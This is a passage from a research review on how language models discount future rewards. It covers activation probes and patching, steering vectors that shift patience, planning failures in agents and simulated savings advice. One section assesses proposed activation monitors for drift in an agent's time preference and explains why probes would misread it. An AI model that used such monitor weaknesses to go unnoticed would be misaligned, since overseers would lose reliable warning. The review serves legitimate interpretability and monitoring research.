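| Patching | "Is this a short-term or long-term goal?" | Layers 24, 26 and 30 | Layers 8 to 11, 18 and 27 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the first four methods agree on layers 17 to 35. That range covers 19 of the 36 layers, so the agreement doesn't narrow the location much. Attention in layer 24 appears repeatedly, which is more specific, but this component may help the model select an answer to any question. The researchers could check by patching it during a choice unrelated to time, such as one between two hotels at the same price.

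The region also encodes information other than time. A probe on the same layers detected with about 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an earlier mistake, using a direction unrelated to the one for time.

The choice of prompts also limits what the patching shows about patience. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a horizon, and both attention and the feed-forward steps mattered. In the ten pairs where neither prompt stated a horizon, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22. Most of this evidence is therefore about how the model handles a stated horizon, and only those ten pairs provide evidence about its default patience, which the Kirby questionnaire is meant to measure.

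### From a graded horizon to a two-way choice

The researchers recorded the model's activations on 4,588 investment prompts to see how it represents a time horizon. Some prompts gave no horizon, and the others gave one between a second and five centuries. The researchers plotted the activations, each a list of 2,560 numbers, in two or three dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The prompts formed clusters ordered by horizon, from seconds to centuries.

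The clearest change came at the turn boundary, where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Every prompt ends with the same few tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn and the word "assistant". Any differences in these tokens' activations must therefore come from the earlier text.

At the closing marker, the activations were ordered by horizon, but those that preceded a choice of the sooner sum overlapped with those that preceded a choice of the later one. By the word "assistant", the two groups had separated. Rios-Sialer and colleagues infer that, across these tokens, attention turns a graded horizon into a two-way choice. This could explain how a model can represent a deadline and still choose badly. In their sample answer to the household prompt, the model picked the $500,000, which would arrive more than nine years after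 the eight-month horizon.

The plots do not prove that the model makes its decision at this point. One token after "assistant", the two groups are separate even at layer 0, where the model has done little more than combine the words of the prompt and can hardly have worked out a choice. More likely, the groups are separate because prompts that lead to different choices also contain different horizons and amounts, which the activations reflect from the start. The researchers call the plots descriptive and did not test the separation statistically. Patching the boundary tokens one at a time would be a more direct test.

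### Steering toward the long term

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows how to build a direction for activation steering from a question about delayed money. The model processes a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week, once with the label of the $10 option filled in as the answer and once with the label of the $100 option. Subtracting one set of activations from the other, over 250 such samples, gives a direction for short-sighted answers.

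Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead used the weights of their layer-26 probe as the direction v. While the model ran, they changed the activations h at a chosen layer to

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes toward the long term and a negative one toward the short term.

The score was the log-probability of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer, averaged over 20 questions. The best setting, layer 22 with an α of 50, raised it from 0.17 to 1.39. That increase of 1.22 multiplies the odds of the long-term answer relative to the short-term one by e^1.22, or about 3.4. If those were the only two possible answers, the probability of the long-term answer on a question with the average score would rise from 54 to 80 percent.

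Steering also changed what the model wrote. When asked what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, it emphasized resilience and shared purpose under long-term steering, and immediate communication and deadlines under short-term steering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated answers to 13 such prompts from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At layer 22, an α of 50 raised the average rating by 2.2 points and an α of −50 lowered it by 4.0. The best setting was close to the point where the text became incoherent, which happened at a strength of 60.

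These results don't show a change in the discount rate k, because the questions did not offer sums of money at different dates. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested choices of that kind on Qwen3-32B, a larger model with 64 layers. They built a direction from 400 questions with short-term and long-term answers, then asked the model to choose between money now and 1 to 100 times as much after a delay of one hour to ten years. The table shows the results of steering at layer 40, averaged over all delays.

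| Steering | Later sum needed to give up $1 now | Later option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term, strength 128 | $8.34 | 36% |
| None | $2.67 | 55% |
| Long-term, strength 128 | $1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. When the model was steered toward the short term and the wait was ten years, it always took the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. Steering with random directions at the same strength had much smaller effects, which did not consistently match the sign of the steering. The shift in choices therefore depended on the specific direction used.

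Strong steering can also overshoot. Three of the eight later sums were at most 10 percent larger than the immediate one. The model steered toward the long term chose to wait in 80 percent of all cases, so even if it accepted every offer of the five larger sums, it must still have waited for almost half of the offers of the three smaller ones. A smaller share of those offers paid at least 5 percent a year, so it must have accepted some that paid less than a savings account would. An operator who wanted a particular δ would have to adjust the steering strength by checking the model's choices.

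Mráz and Shenk caution that the direction may also represent urgency or abstraction, since long-term answers tend to be more abstract. Moderate long-term steering also helped the model pass more common-sense checks on a travel-planning test, which does not offer larger rewards for waiting. Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term, which would be easier if it worked equally well.

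### Why the best layer to read is not the best to steer

In Qwen3-4B, the probe was most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 26, steering with an α of 50 raised the average rating by only 1.0 point, and an α of −50 barely lowered it.

A probe can work wherever activations correlate with the answer, whether or not later layers use them. Steering has to be applied before the model finishes the relevant computation. According to the patching results, much of that computation happens in layers 20 to 24, so steering at layer 21 can still influence it, while steering at layer 26 is mostly too late.

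In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Google's Gemma-3-27B. They trained probes on the model's choices between tasks. The probes generalized best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23.

The best layer to steer can depend on the test. In Qwen3-32B, the probe behind the steering direction was most accurate at layer 24 or 32, depending on the test questions, but steering moved choices between short-term and long-term answers most at layer 44. When Mráz and Shenk repeated the money test with some randomness in the answers, layer 44 had the smallest effect of the seven they tried and layer 32 the largest. Steering that makes a model favor long-term answers may therefore have relatively little effect on its choices about money.

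The size of the push may explain part of these differences. The average length of activations in Qwen3-32B grew from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48, so the same α was a weaker push relative to the activations in later layers. Scaling α to the length of the activations at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

### Steering risk also changes patience

Leng and Nguyen found that steering a model's risk preference can also change its time preference. They trained a probe using prompts that elicited cautious or risk-seeking answers, which gave them a "risk axis" in several models' activations. Steering toward risk-seeking lowered the models' implied discount rate, making them more patient, and steering toward risk aversion raised it. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money with someone else, and that effect varied by model.

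The researchers note that risk aversion and patience tend to go together in people. Pushing the models toward risk aversion made them less patient, the opposite of the human pattern. This seems to conflict with the paper's title, which says that the coupling of risk and time preferences "Mirrors Human Biases", but the human-like results came from the study's first stage, in which the models showed risk aversion and discounting as separate tendencies. Leng dropped the phrase from the title of a January 2026 talk, and the abstract on the Metrics and Models website suggests that risk and patience are linked differently inside models.

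The two links also rest on different kinds of evidence. The human result comes from comparing different people, and cautious people may differ in other ways, such as being careful planners. Researchers got the model result by changing one thing in the same model. Making one person more averse to risk might reduce that person's patience too.

There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a chooser values a sum x at x^ρ, with a lower ρ meaning more risk aversion, and believes that a later payment has a 90 percent chance of arriving. To give up $100 now, the chooser needs a later sum of

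100 × 0.9^(−1/ρ)

Risk aversion can look like impatience. Suppose a model values x dollars at x^ρ, where a lower ρ means more risk aversion, and believes a later payment has a 90% chance of arriving. Even if it doesn't discount the future, it will want about $111 later to give up $100 now when ρ is 1, and about $123 when ρ is 0.5. The amounts are the same if the payment is guaranteed but a year away and the model's discount factor δ is 0.9 per year. Steering could therefore have changed how the models value risk or extra money without affecting their time preference. Researchers could check by estimating ρ from gambles under the same steering.

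The side effect matters for agents whatever its cause. A company that steers an agent to be cautious with investments might also make it more willing to take a smaller payment now instead of a larger one later.

### Whether activations could warn of a shift

Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose monitoring a model's activations as it runs and intervening if they drift from the expected pattern. Their evidence extends a little beyond one small model, because they repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Attention mattered most at about the same relative depth in these models, 60 to 70 percent of the way through. But patching the best single layer recovered about 90 percent of the score gap in the smallest models and only 18 to 30 percent in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable, because those models may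 have barely distinguished between the two prompts. Still, a monitor for a large model would probably have to cover many layers.

The existing probes would be poor at detecting shifts in an agent's time preference because they detect what a text is about. An agent could look patient because it opened a pension document, or impatient because it read an urgent email. The direction that Mráz and Shenk used for steering correctly classified only 77 percent of answers that contained no explicit words about time. At that error rate, it would misread about 23 of every 100 steps an agent took.

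A monitor for patience might also need a different threshold for each role the model plays. In Gilg and colleagues' study, the probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when the prompt gave the model an evil persona. Researchers would have to test the monitor over many turns too, since the money experiments on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B used single questions.

Even an accurate monitor could not distinguish warranted shifts in time preference from unwarranted ones, because an agent's activations should also change when there is a legitimate reason, such as a user mentioning that rent is due on Friday.

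Gilg and colleagues' method is a better starting point, because they trained their probe on choices the model had made. Their probe also predicted the model's preferences better than one trained on a separate program's representation of the same text. For delayed money, researchers could train a probe on offers close to a model's indifference point, where small changes in context can change the choice. The probe would be useful as a warning if it predicted these changes in choice better than the amounts, dates and wording did.

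## Patience and planning in tasks with many steps

An agent working through a long task can end up with a small, early reward even if it gives later rewards full weight. Suppose a user asks an agent to earn as much as possible from an orchard over ten years, and the agent sells the trees for timber in the first month. It may not have looked ahead to the harvests, or it may have underestimated how much fruit the trees would bear. Or it may have started with a good plan and lost track of the ten-year goal after hundreds of steps about invoices and repairs. An observer who estimated the agent's discount factor δ from the sale would get a low value in all three cases, although the agent never discounted the later money.

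A question such as "$55 today or $75 in 61 days" states both rewards, so an agent is unlikely to misjudge them. In a long task, the agent has to work out the later reward. If it chooses badly because it misjudged the later reward, telling it to be patient will not help.

### Discounting and one-step planning

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, include both discounting and limited planning in one model of an agent's choices. When the agent plans fully, it values an action as

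immediate gain + δ × (value of the best course of action from the next step on)

On any decision, however, the agent has a probability ω of planning only one step ahead and counting only the immediate gain. Full planning with δ = 0 gives the same result.

For example, an agent might manage a fishery for two seasons. Heavy fishing earns 4 in the first season and 2 in the second, while light fishing earns 1 in the first and 8 in the second.

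| Agent | Value of heavy fishing | Value of light fishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans fully, δ = 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 8 = 9 | Light |
| Plans fully, δ = 0.4 | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 | Heavy |
| Plans one step ahead (ω = 1), δ = 1 | 4 | 1 | Heavy |

The second and third agents make the same choice for different reasons. If next season's catch after light fishing rose from 8 to 12, light fishing would be worth 5.8 to the agent with a δ of 0.4, and that agent would switch to it. The one-step planner would still fish heavily, even if the later catch were 1,000.

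An agent with an ω of 0.4 and a δ of 1 would fish heavily about 40 percent of the time, whether the later catch was 8 or 1,000. A researcher can therefore distinguish steep discounting from occasional failure to look ahead by varying the later reward and repeating each version many times. This doesn't work when δ is 0, because the agent then always behaves as if it were planning only one step.

The full model also allows for a tendency to repeat the previous action, for imprecise choices between actions of similar value, and for a probability ε of choosing at random. With n available actions, the probability of action a is

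P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)·p_full(a) + ω·p_one(a)] + ε/n

where p_full and p_one are the probabilities of choosing a under full and one-step planning. If the model left out ε, random choices could distort the estimates of δ and ω. Even with these additions, Abels and colleagues caution that the fit does not uniquely separate what an agent values from how it decides. An agent that puts little into a shared project may discount the later benefits, fail to foresee them, or not care about its partner.

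### Whether questionnaire answers predict play

Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured by questionnaire carry over to a task with several steps. They used three open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. In one game, the players contributed to a common fund, and in another, they paid to avert a shared loss. In the third, which is closest to intertemporal choice, both players drew on a stock that regrew each round but collapsed if they took too much.

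The same models also took 15 choice tests about sharing money and paying for environmental benefits. When tested without a persona, all three gave a partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. They also gave environmental benefits less weight in the games than their test answers had suggested. In every game, each model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted.

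This was true even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. The models may be more generous when answering questions about generosity than when playing the game.

The tests covered social and environmental preferences, not time preferences, so these results do not show that a low k on the Kirby questionnaire fails to predict patient behavior. But they are a reason to check that it does before relying on it. Behavior in one game was a better guide to behavior in another. A model of choice fitted to one game usually predicted the actions in the next at least as accurately as a model that combined the agent's persona instructions with perfect planning.

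The fitted model also predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. That version left out discounting, one-step planning and the other departures from perfect play all at once, so the comparison does not show how much each improved the predictions.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* tests whether an agent can stick to a decision to wait. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, a simulated 20-minute marshmallow test. At each step, the prompt stated how many minutes had passed, and the model chose to wait or eat. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting until the end earned two.

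Across 19,200 runs, agents waited to the end in 75.9 percent, ate at the first decision in 12.5 percent and ate later in 11.6 percent. Discounting could explain the runs that ended at the first decision, because an agent that discounts exponentially with a discount factor (δ) below about 0.966 per minute would prefer one point now to two in 20 minutes.

Discounting does not explain why an agent would wait for a while and then eat. The two-point reward gets closer every minute, while eating is always worth one point. An agent that prefers to wait with 20 minutes left should therefore prefer it even more strongly with 10 minutes left, whether its discounting is exponential, hyperbolic or present-biased.

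Occasional lapses fit these later failures better. An average lapse rate of about 0.7 percent per decision is enough to end 11.6 percent of all runs over the remaining 19 decisions. At that rate, an agent that had to wait through 100 decisions would fail about half the time. The true rate varied with the prompt, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how an agent that almost always chooses to wait can still be unreliable over a long task.

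The personas had by far the largest effects. At any minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 7.6 times as high for an older person as for an adult. The odds for someone neutral about sweets were 3 percent of those for someone who craved them. When the prompt gave neither an age nor a level of craving, nearly every run reached the end. The overall figure of 75.9 percent therefore depends on the researchers' mix of personas and is a poor guide to how the model behaves by default.

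In half of the runs, agents could see what the other five in their group had done. This raised the odds that an agent would eat in any given minute by about 28 percent, but the share that waited to the end fell only from 76.3 to 75.4 percent. The shift was unwarranted because the others' choices did not affect the reward for waiting. The agents may have copied one another, but the statistical model could not test this because it did not include how many others each agent had seen eat.

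The researchers also expected that requiring the agent to question itself before each decision would help it wait, but 74.1 percent of these agents waited to the end, compared with 77.6 percent when self-questioning was optional. Nearly two-thirds of the difference arose at the first decision. The researchers suggest that thinking about the choice then may have drawn attention to the temptation. An extra reasoning step does not reliably prevent impatience, at least in this model.

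### Patience inferred from a job search

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred discount factors from a task in which the model had to estimate the value of waiting. The model played an unemployed worker who received a job offer every day and could either accept it and earn the same daily wage for life, or collect a benefit that day and get a new offer the next. The prompt stated the average wage, how much offers varied and the daily chance of death.

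A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage. Leaving aside the chance of death, a worker with benefit b should accept wage w if

w/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δ × (expected value of continuing tomorrow)

The lowest wage the worker accepts, called the reservation wage, therefore reveals δ. Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and every offer is either $100 or $200 a day, with equal probability. Accepting $100 is worth 100/(1 − δ). Rejecting it gives $50 today and, if the worker accepts tomorrow's offer, an average of $150 a day from then on, which is worth 50 + 150δ/(1 − δ). The two values are equal when δ is 0.5, so a worker who accepts the $100 appears to have a δ of 0.5 or less.

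A daily discount factor (δ) of 0.5 would mean extreme impatience, because it makes $100 in a week worth 78 cents now. Cook and colleagues found average values between about 0.2 and 0.8 in open models, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Even at 0.8, $100 in a week would be worth only $21 now. It would be worth about $99 at a hyperbolic discount rate (k) of 0.0016, the Kirby score of several other models.

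The models probably did not discount this steeply. The goal in the job-search prompt was to maximize lifetime income, so a model following it would have weighted every day equally, apart from adjusting for the chance of death. A low δ here mainly means that the model stopped searching too early to maximize its income.

The reservation wages also suggest that the models did not calculate the value of waiting. A higher chance of death makes waiting less attractive, so it should lower the reservation wage. It had no detectable effect in seven of the eight models for which the researchers report this analysis, and it raised the reservation wage in the eighth, OLMo 2. In all eight, the reservation wage was higher when the average wage was higher. A simple rule, such as accepting any wage comfortably above average, would produce this pattern. The evidence is not conclusive, because steep discounting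 could also make a model insensitive to small changes in the chance of death.

Many choices did not fit any δ. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted jobs that paid less than the unemployment benefit. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost every offer. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always had a clear reservation wage, and 874 of its 1,080 analyzed reservation wages corresponded to a possible δ. The same was true of 700 of 1,029 for Phi 4 and 273 of 618 for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a version with extra training in reasoning.

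The wording also changed the estimates, although the mathematical problem stayed the same. Compared with a version about selling a financial asset, the job-search wording raised δ by 0.46 in Mistral Small 3.1 but lowered it by 0.38 in Phi 4. Cook and colleagues suggest that the models recognized the job search as a textbook problem, which pushed most of them toward patience. It is less clear why recognizing the problem would make Phi 4 less patient. Personas had little effect and accounted for at most about 6 percent of the variation in responses.

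### Choosing money that arrives too late

An agent that ignores a deadline can look patient when it has made a planning mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by giving each of 30 models 960 versions of their prompt, which offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the later sum.

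| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The researchers call a choice coherent if it can pay out before the deadline. For deadlines of one to five years, Qwen3-4B scored 24 percent on coherence. It chose the later sum more often as the deadline increased from one year to five, even though that sum would arrive too late in every case. It may have associated longer deadlines with longer investments without checking whether the investment would pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 50 percent because its answers followed the order of the options.

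Most open models of about this size or smaller scored below 50 percent. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's o3 scored 95 to 100 percent.

A model that always took the sooner sum would score 100 percent, so a high score alone does not show that a model used the deadline. The results without a deadline rule out that explanation for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which usually preferred the later sum when it could be useful.

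The scores do not rule out the fixed ten-year cutoff that Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect in the Claude models, because the correct answer also changes at ten years. Moving the later payment to three years would test for this cutoff. With a five-year deadline, a model that compared the dates would accept the later payment, while a model with a fixed ten-year cutoff would still refuse it.

The researchers also note that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose differently depending on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, which left time for both payments to arrive. The order effect is a fault, but it does not show that the models failed to understand the shorter deadlines.

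### Early choices that look good locally

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied failure to look ahead in tasks where discounting is not an issue. In most of their experiments, an agent answered questions by moving through a database of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it might move from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The researchers made sure that a correct route existed, and they set traps in the form of first moves that looked relevant but led away from the answer.

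The researchers compared four ways of choosing a move. The simplest took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial routes but still ranked them by the scores of the moves already made. Lookahead tried a short continuation of each move before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, used lookahead more thoroughly. The table gives averages across their datasets.

| Measure | Best immediate score | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
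|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell for a trap at the first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The first move caused most of the difference between the methods. They performed about equally when the researchers forced them all to start correctly, and they all failed when forced into a trap. Beam search considered more options but still made the initial mistake, because it judged those options by the same immediate scores.

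Wang and colleagues also proved that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. In the fishery example, an agent that sees only the 4 and the 1 will fish heavily, however large the later catch from light fishing becomes. A wider search does not solve this, because a designer can always add enough attractive first moves to push the best one out of the search.

FLARE works in four stages:

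1. A language model proposes a limited set of possible actions.
2. The agent simulates where they lead, by default up to three steps ahead.
3. A language model compares the simulated outcomes, and their scores count toward the first action that led to them.
4. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again from its new position.

Because the agent plans again after every action, a poor forecast does not commit it to a whole sequence of actions. On one set of difficult questions, average accuracy rose from 59.8 percent with immediate scores to 71.8 percent with FLARE. In one of the two agent designs, FLARE raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.2 to 73.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model and the researchers' default, reached 58.1 percent with FLARE, almost the same as GPT-4o without it.

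These results show that lookahead helps, but not that models can't plan by reasoning. The researchers defined "reasoning" as choosing by the score of the next step, but a model that writes out several possible futures before acting could be looking ahead within its reasoning. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4 percent of the time, an agent using FLARE 77.8 percent, and a standard agent with neither 61.3 percent. Training may therefore provide much of the same benefit as FLARE.

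FLARE also needs a way to simulate what will happen. That is fairly easy in a database, but an agent managing a business has to predict what customers and competitors will do. Looking further ahead will not help much if those predictions are wrong.

### Running a simulated business

Recent models do much better than earlier ones on long tasks with a fixed goal. *Business Arena* (2026) cites evidence from long programming tasks that frontier models can work coherently for extended periods. It identifies changing environments with delayed feedback as the next challenge. Business simulations have both features, but their scores depend on many other abilities besides patience.

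*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated startup for one year. Each model started with $200,000, managed employees, chose contracts and had to cover a growing payroll. Only three models consistently finished above the starting amount across three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million.

One common failure was taking on too much work at once. If the agent expected its employees to finish everything, it misjudged their capacity and may not have discounted later revenue at all, even though its behavior can look like impatience for revenue.

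*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) used longer delays and less complete information. An agent ran a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with business customers. Spending reduced its cash at once, while the benefits of better software and a stronger reputation came later. The agent had to infer customer satisfaction from indirect signs such as cancellations and complaints.

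The score was the company's cash on day 500, and the simulation ended early if the cash fell below zero. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each finished with more than $1 million in their best run, but even they did not consistently make a profit across three runs. No model matched a simple rule-based program. The results date from June 2026.

The strongest agents looked ahead by writing programs to forecast cancellations, the timing of payments and future cash under different plans, so one-step planning cannot explain all of their remaining problems. The researchers also found that better forecasts of delayed consequences were associated with better results.

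The agents' strategies also differed in ways that a single discount factor would hide. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its approach until late in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely early on, then became more passive once it had built up cash. It won more customers than Fable 5 at first but had lost them all partway through the simulation. A constant δ does not explain this change. Opus 4.8 may have lost track of the need to maintain the business, or it may have decided that holding cash was safer.

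Claude Opus 4.7 cut spending early and focused on preserving cash. This could reflect a preference for money now over growth later, but it could also be a sensible response to the risk of bankruptcy or the result of a pessimistic forecast. Before each major cut, researchers could ask the agent to forecast its cash on day 500 with and without the cut. If it forecasts less cash with the cut and the company is in no danger of bankruptcy, a preference for money now becomes a more plausible explanation. If it wrongly forecasts more cash with the cut, the problem is its forecast.

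In some simulations, the main differences between models have little to do with time. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, had eight models take turns running a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days, while another model ran the farms, shops and competing roaster. The most profitable models charged more for their coffee, and the best one also paid much less for its supplies. Weaker models traded at thin margins, and a model that does this can lose money on every sale, however patient it is.

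## Advice and decisions about savings

Around half of adults in the United States and Britain reported using AI tools for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates what would happen to people who followed the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year of their adult lives. Older language models discounted future money steeply, but the simulated people saved as if they valued spending more the later it came.

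### From a short prompt to a lifetime of saving

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three short prompts, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend in the coming year, and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 sets of prompts. The sets averaged 97 words, and fewer than half mentioned a dollar amount.

They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22, with no savings, until death at 89 or earlier. In each simulated year, the program picks a random set of prompts from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending and four types of investment. The program then draws random changes in pay, employment and investment returns before the next year. GPT-5.2 has no memory of previous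 years.

In one example, a simulated 26-year-old takes home $62,223 a year and has $24,380 saved. The prompt came from a respondent who wanted "to go out more and enjoy my life without sacrificing my savings." GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15 to 25 percent of gross pay, and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into saving $17,845, or 29 percent of take-home pay, and spending the other $44,378.

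The conversion may be wrong here. It put $5,400 into safe assets, which is exactly twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the range meant for fun. If GPT-5 Mini counted the fun money as savings, the advice was actually to save 20 percent. But $5,400 is also within $5 of what this person would need to complete an emergency fund of four and a half months' income, so the example is ambiguous. To check the conversion more generally, the researchers had GPT-5.2 give dollar amounts directly, and the lifetime paths of spending and stockholding were very similar to those from the converted advice.

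### A discount factor above one

The researchers measured how patient the advice was by comparing it with a life-cycle model, a standard economic model in which a person plans spending, saving and investment over a lifetime with uncertain pay, returns and date of death. They solved the model for about 24,000 combinations of discount factor (δ) and risk aversion (γ), then chose the combination whose predicted savings and stockholdings were closest to those the advice had produced.

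| Source of the advice | δ per year | Weight of spending 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, people's own prompts | 1.034 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, people's own prompts | 1.032 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, people's own prompts | 1.054 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2, structured prompt | 0.990 | 0.74 |

With a δ of 1.034, the benefit of a given amount of spending counts 2.7 times as much in 30 years as it does today. With a δ of 0.99, it counts about three-quarters as much.

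These figures are not comparable with the discount factors from choices between sums of money, because δ here applies to the benefit a person gets from spending, not to the dollars. Nor does a weight of 2.7 mean that the person plans to spend 2.7 times as much later. If there were no risk and savings earned a return of r, the best plan would multiply spending each year by

[δ(1 + r)]^(1/γ)

For GPT-5.2 with people's own prompts, γ was 5.3. With a return of 2 percent, planned spending would rise by 1.0 percent a year, or 35 percent over 30 years. With the structured prompt, γ was 4.7, and planned spending would rise by only 6 percent over the same period.

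The value of δ is less certain than three decimal places suggest. In a March 2026 draft, Choukhmane and colleagues put the GPT-5.2 estimate at 1.044, which raises the 30-year weight from 2.7 to 3.6. But in both versions, every estimate from people's own prompts was above one for all three models.

### Why the advice looks so patient

Few people would say they care more about their spending at 70 than at 40, so a δ above one probably does not describe a real preference. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.2 applied rules of thumb. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31 percent were multiples of 10 percent, and of the amounts, 34 percent were multiples of $5,000. It mentioned an emergency fund or similar cash reserve in 84 percent of its answers, although only 6 percent of respondents had raised the subject.

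The pattern over a working life also looks like a rule. The table compares employed people who followed the advice with those who followed the life-cycle model's plan. A negative saving rate means they spent more than their take-home pay.

| Age | Saving rate, advice | Saving rate, life-cycle plan | Yearly spending, advice | Yearly spending, life-cycle plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 21% | 40% | $35,000 | $25,000 |
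| 30–39 | 19% | 23% | $48,000 | $43,000 |
| 40–49 | 18% | −4% | $54,000 | $65,000 |
| 50–59 | 14% | −48% | $55,000 | $86,000 |
| 60–64 | 7% | −98% | $53,000 | $99,000 |

People who followed the advice saved close to 20 percent of their pay until they were about 50, while under the life-cycle plan they would have saved heavily when young and then drawn on their savings. They therefore look less patient in their twenties than the plan implies, and much more patient in their fifties. A single δ averages over this difference. A fixed saving rate explains the pattern better, and a model can recommend one without weighing the present against the future.

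Another possibility is that GPT-5.2 allowed for bequests. In the life-cycle model, money left at death has no value, so a person who saves for their children would appear to have a very high δ. However, respondents rarely mentioned leaving money to anyone.

GPT-5.2 may also set high targets because people tend to miss them. If a user who aims to save 20 percent usually saves 12, an adviser who wants the user to save 12 percent should recommend 20. The March draft compares such advice to a commitment device, something that helps people avoid saving too little. The simulated people followed the advice exactly, so any allowance for missed targets would look like extra patience.

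GPT-5.2's assumptions about the future could also affect its savings advice. The researchers did not add expected returns or Social Security rules to people's own prompts. If GPT-5.2 assumed lower returns or a smaller pension than the simulation provided, it would recommend more saving. A high balance could therefore result from either patience or pessimistic assumptions.

The structured prompt lowered δ to 0.99, but it changed many things at once. It gave all the person's balances, along with investment returns and tax rules, and told the model to act as an adviser with academic training in life-cycle planning. It also stated that the user was single, had no dependents and did not care about wealth after death. The drop in δ is therefore consistent with the bequest explanation, but also with better planning or more realistic assumptions about returns. Researchers could separate these explanations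 by adding the statements one at a time to people's own prompts. They could also test whether the model deliberately recommends extra saving to allow for missed targets, by adding that the user's bank will transfer the recommended amount automatically. If so, the model should recommend less when the transfer is automatic.

### What too much patience costs

People who save too much give up pleasures such as travel, time off or an earlier retirement. In the simulation, employed people aged 60 to 64 who had followed GPT-5.2's advice held an average of $2.15 million and spent $53,000 a year. Their savings alone would cover that spending for 40 years, but nobody in the simulation lives past 89. The average is probably higher than a typical person's balance, because a few people with lucky investments raise it.

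The life-cycle plan left people of the same age with $1.32 million and let them spend $99,000 a year. Most users would lose less than the $46,000 gap suggests, because few could save 40 percent of their pay in their twenties, as the plan requires. The comparison also doesn't count money left to heirs as a benefit.

The advice stayed cautious after retirement. More than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals were 4 percent of savings or less, in line with a well-known rule for making retirement money last. In the simulation, safe assets earned 2 percent a year and stocks averaged 6.4 percentage points more, so a portfolio half in stocks earned about 5 percent before tax. Someone who withdraws 4 percent or less from such a portfolio may never reduce the balance and will probably die with most of it unspent. With the structured prompt, only 9 percent of recommended withdrawals were that low,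 according to the March draft.

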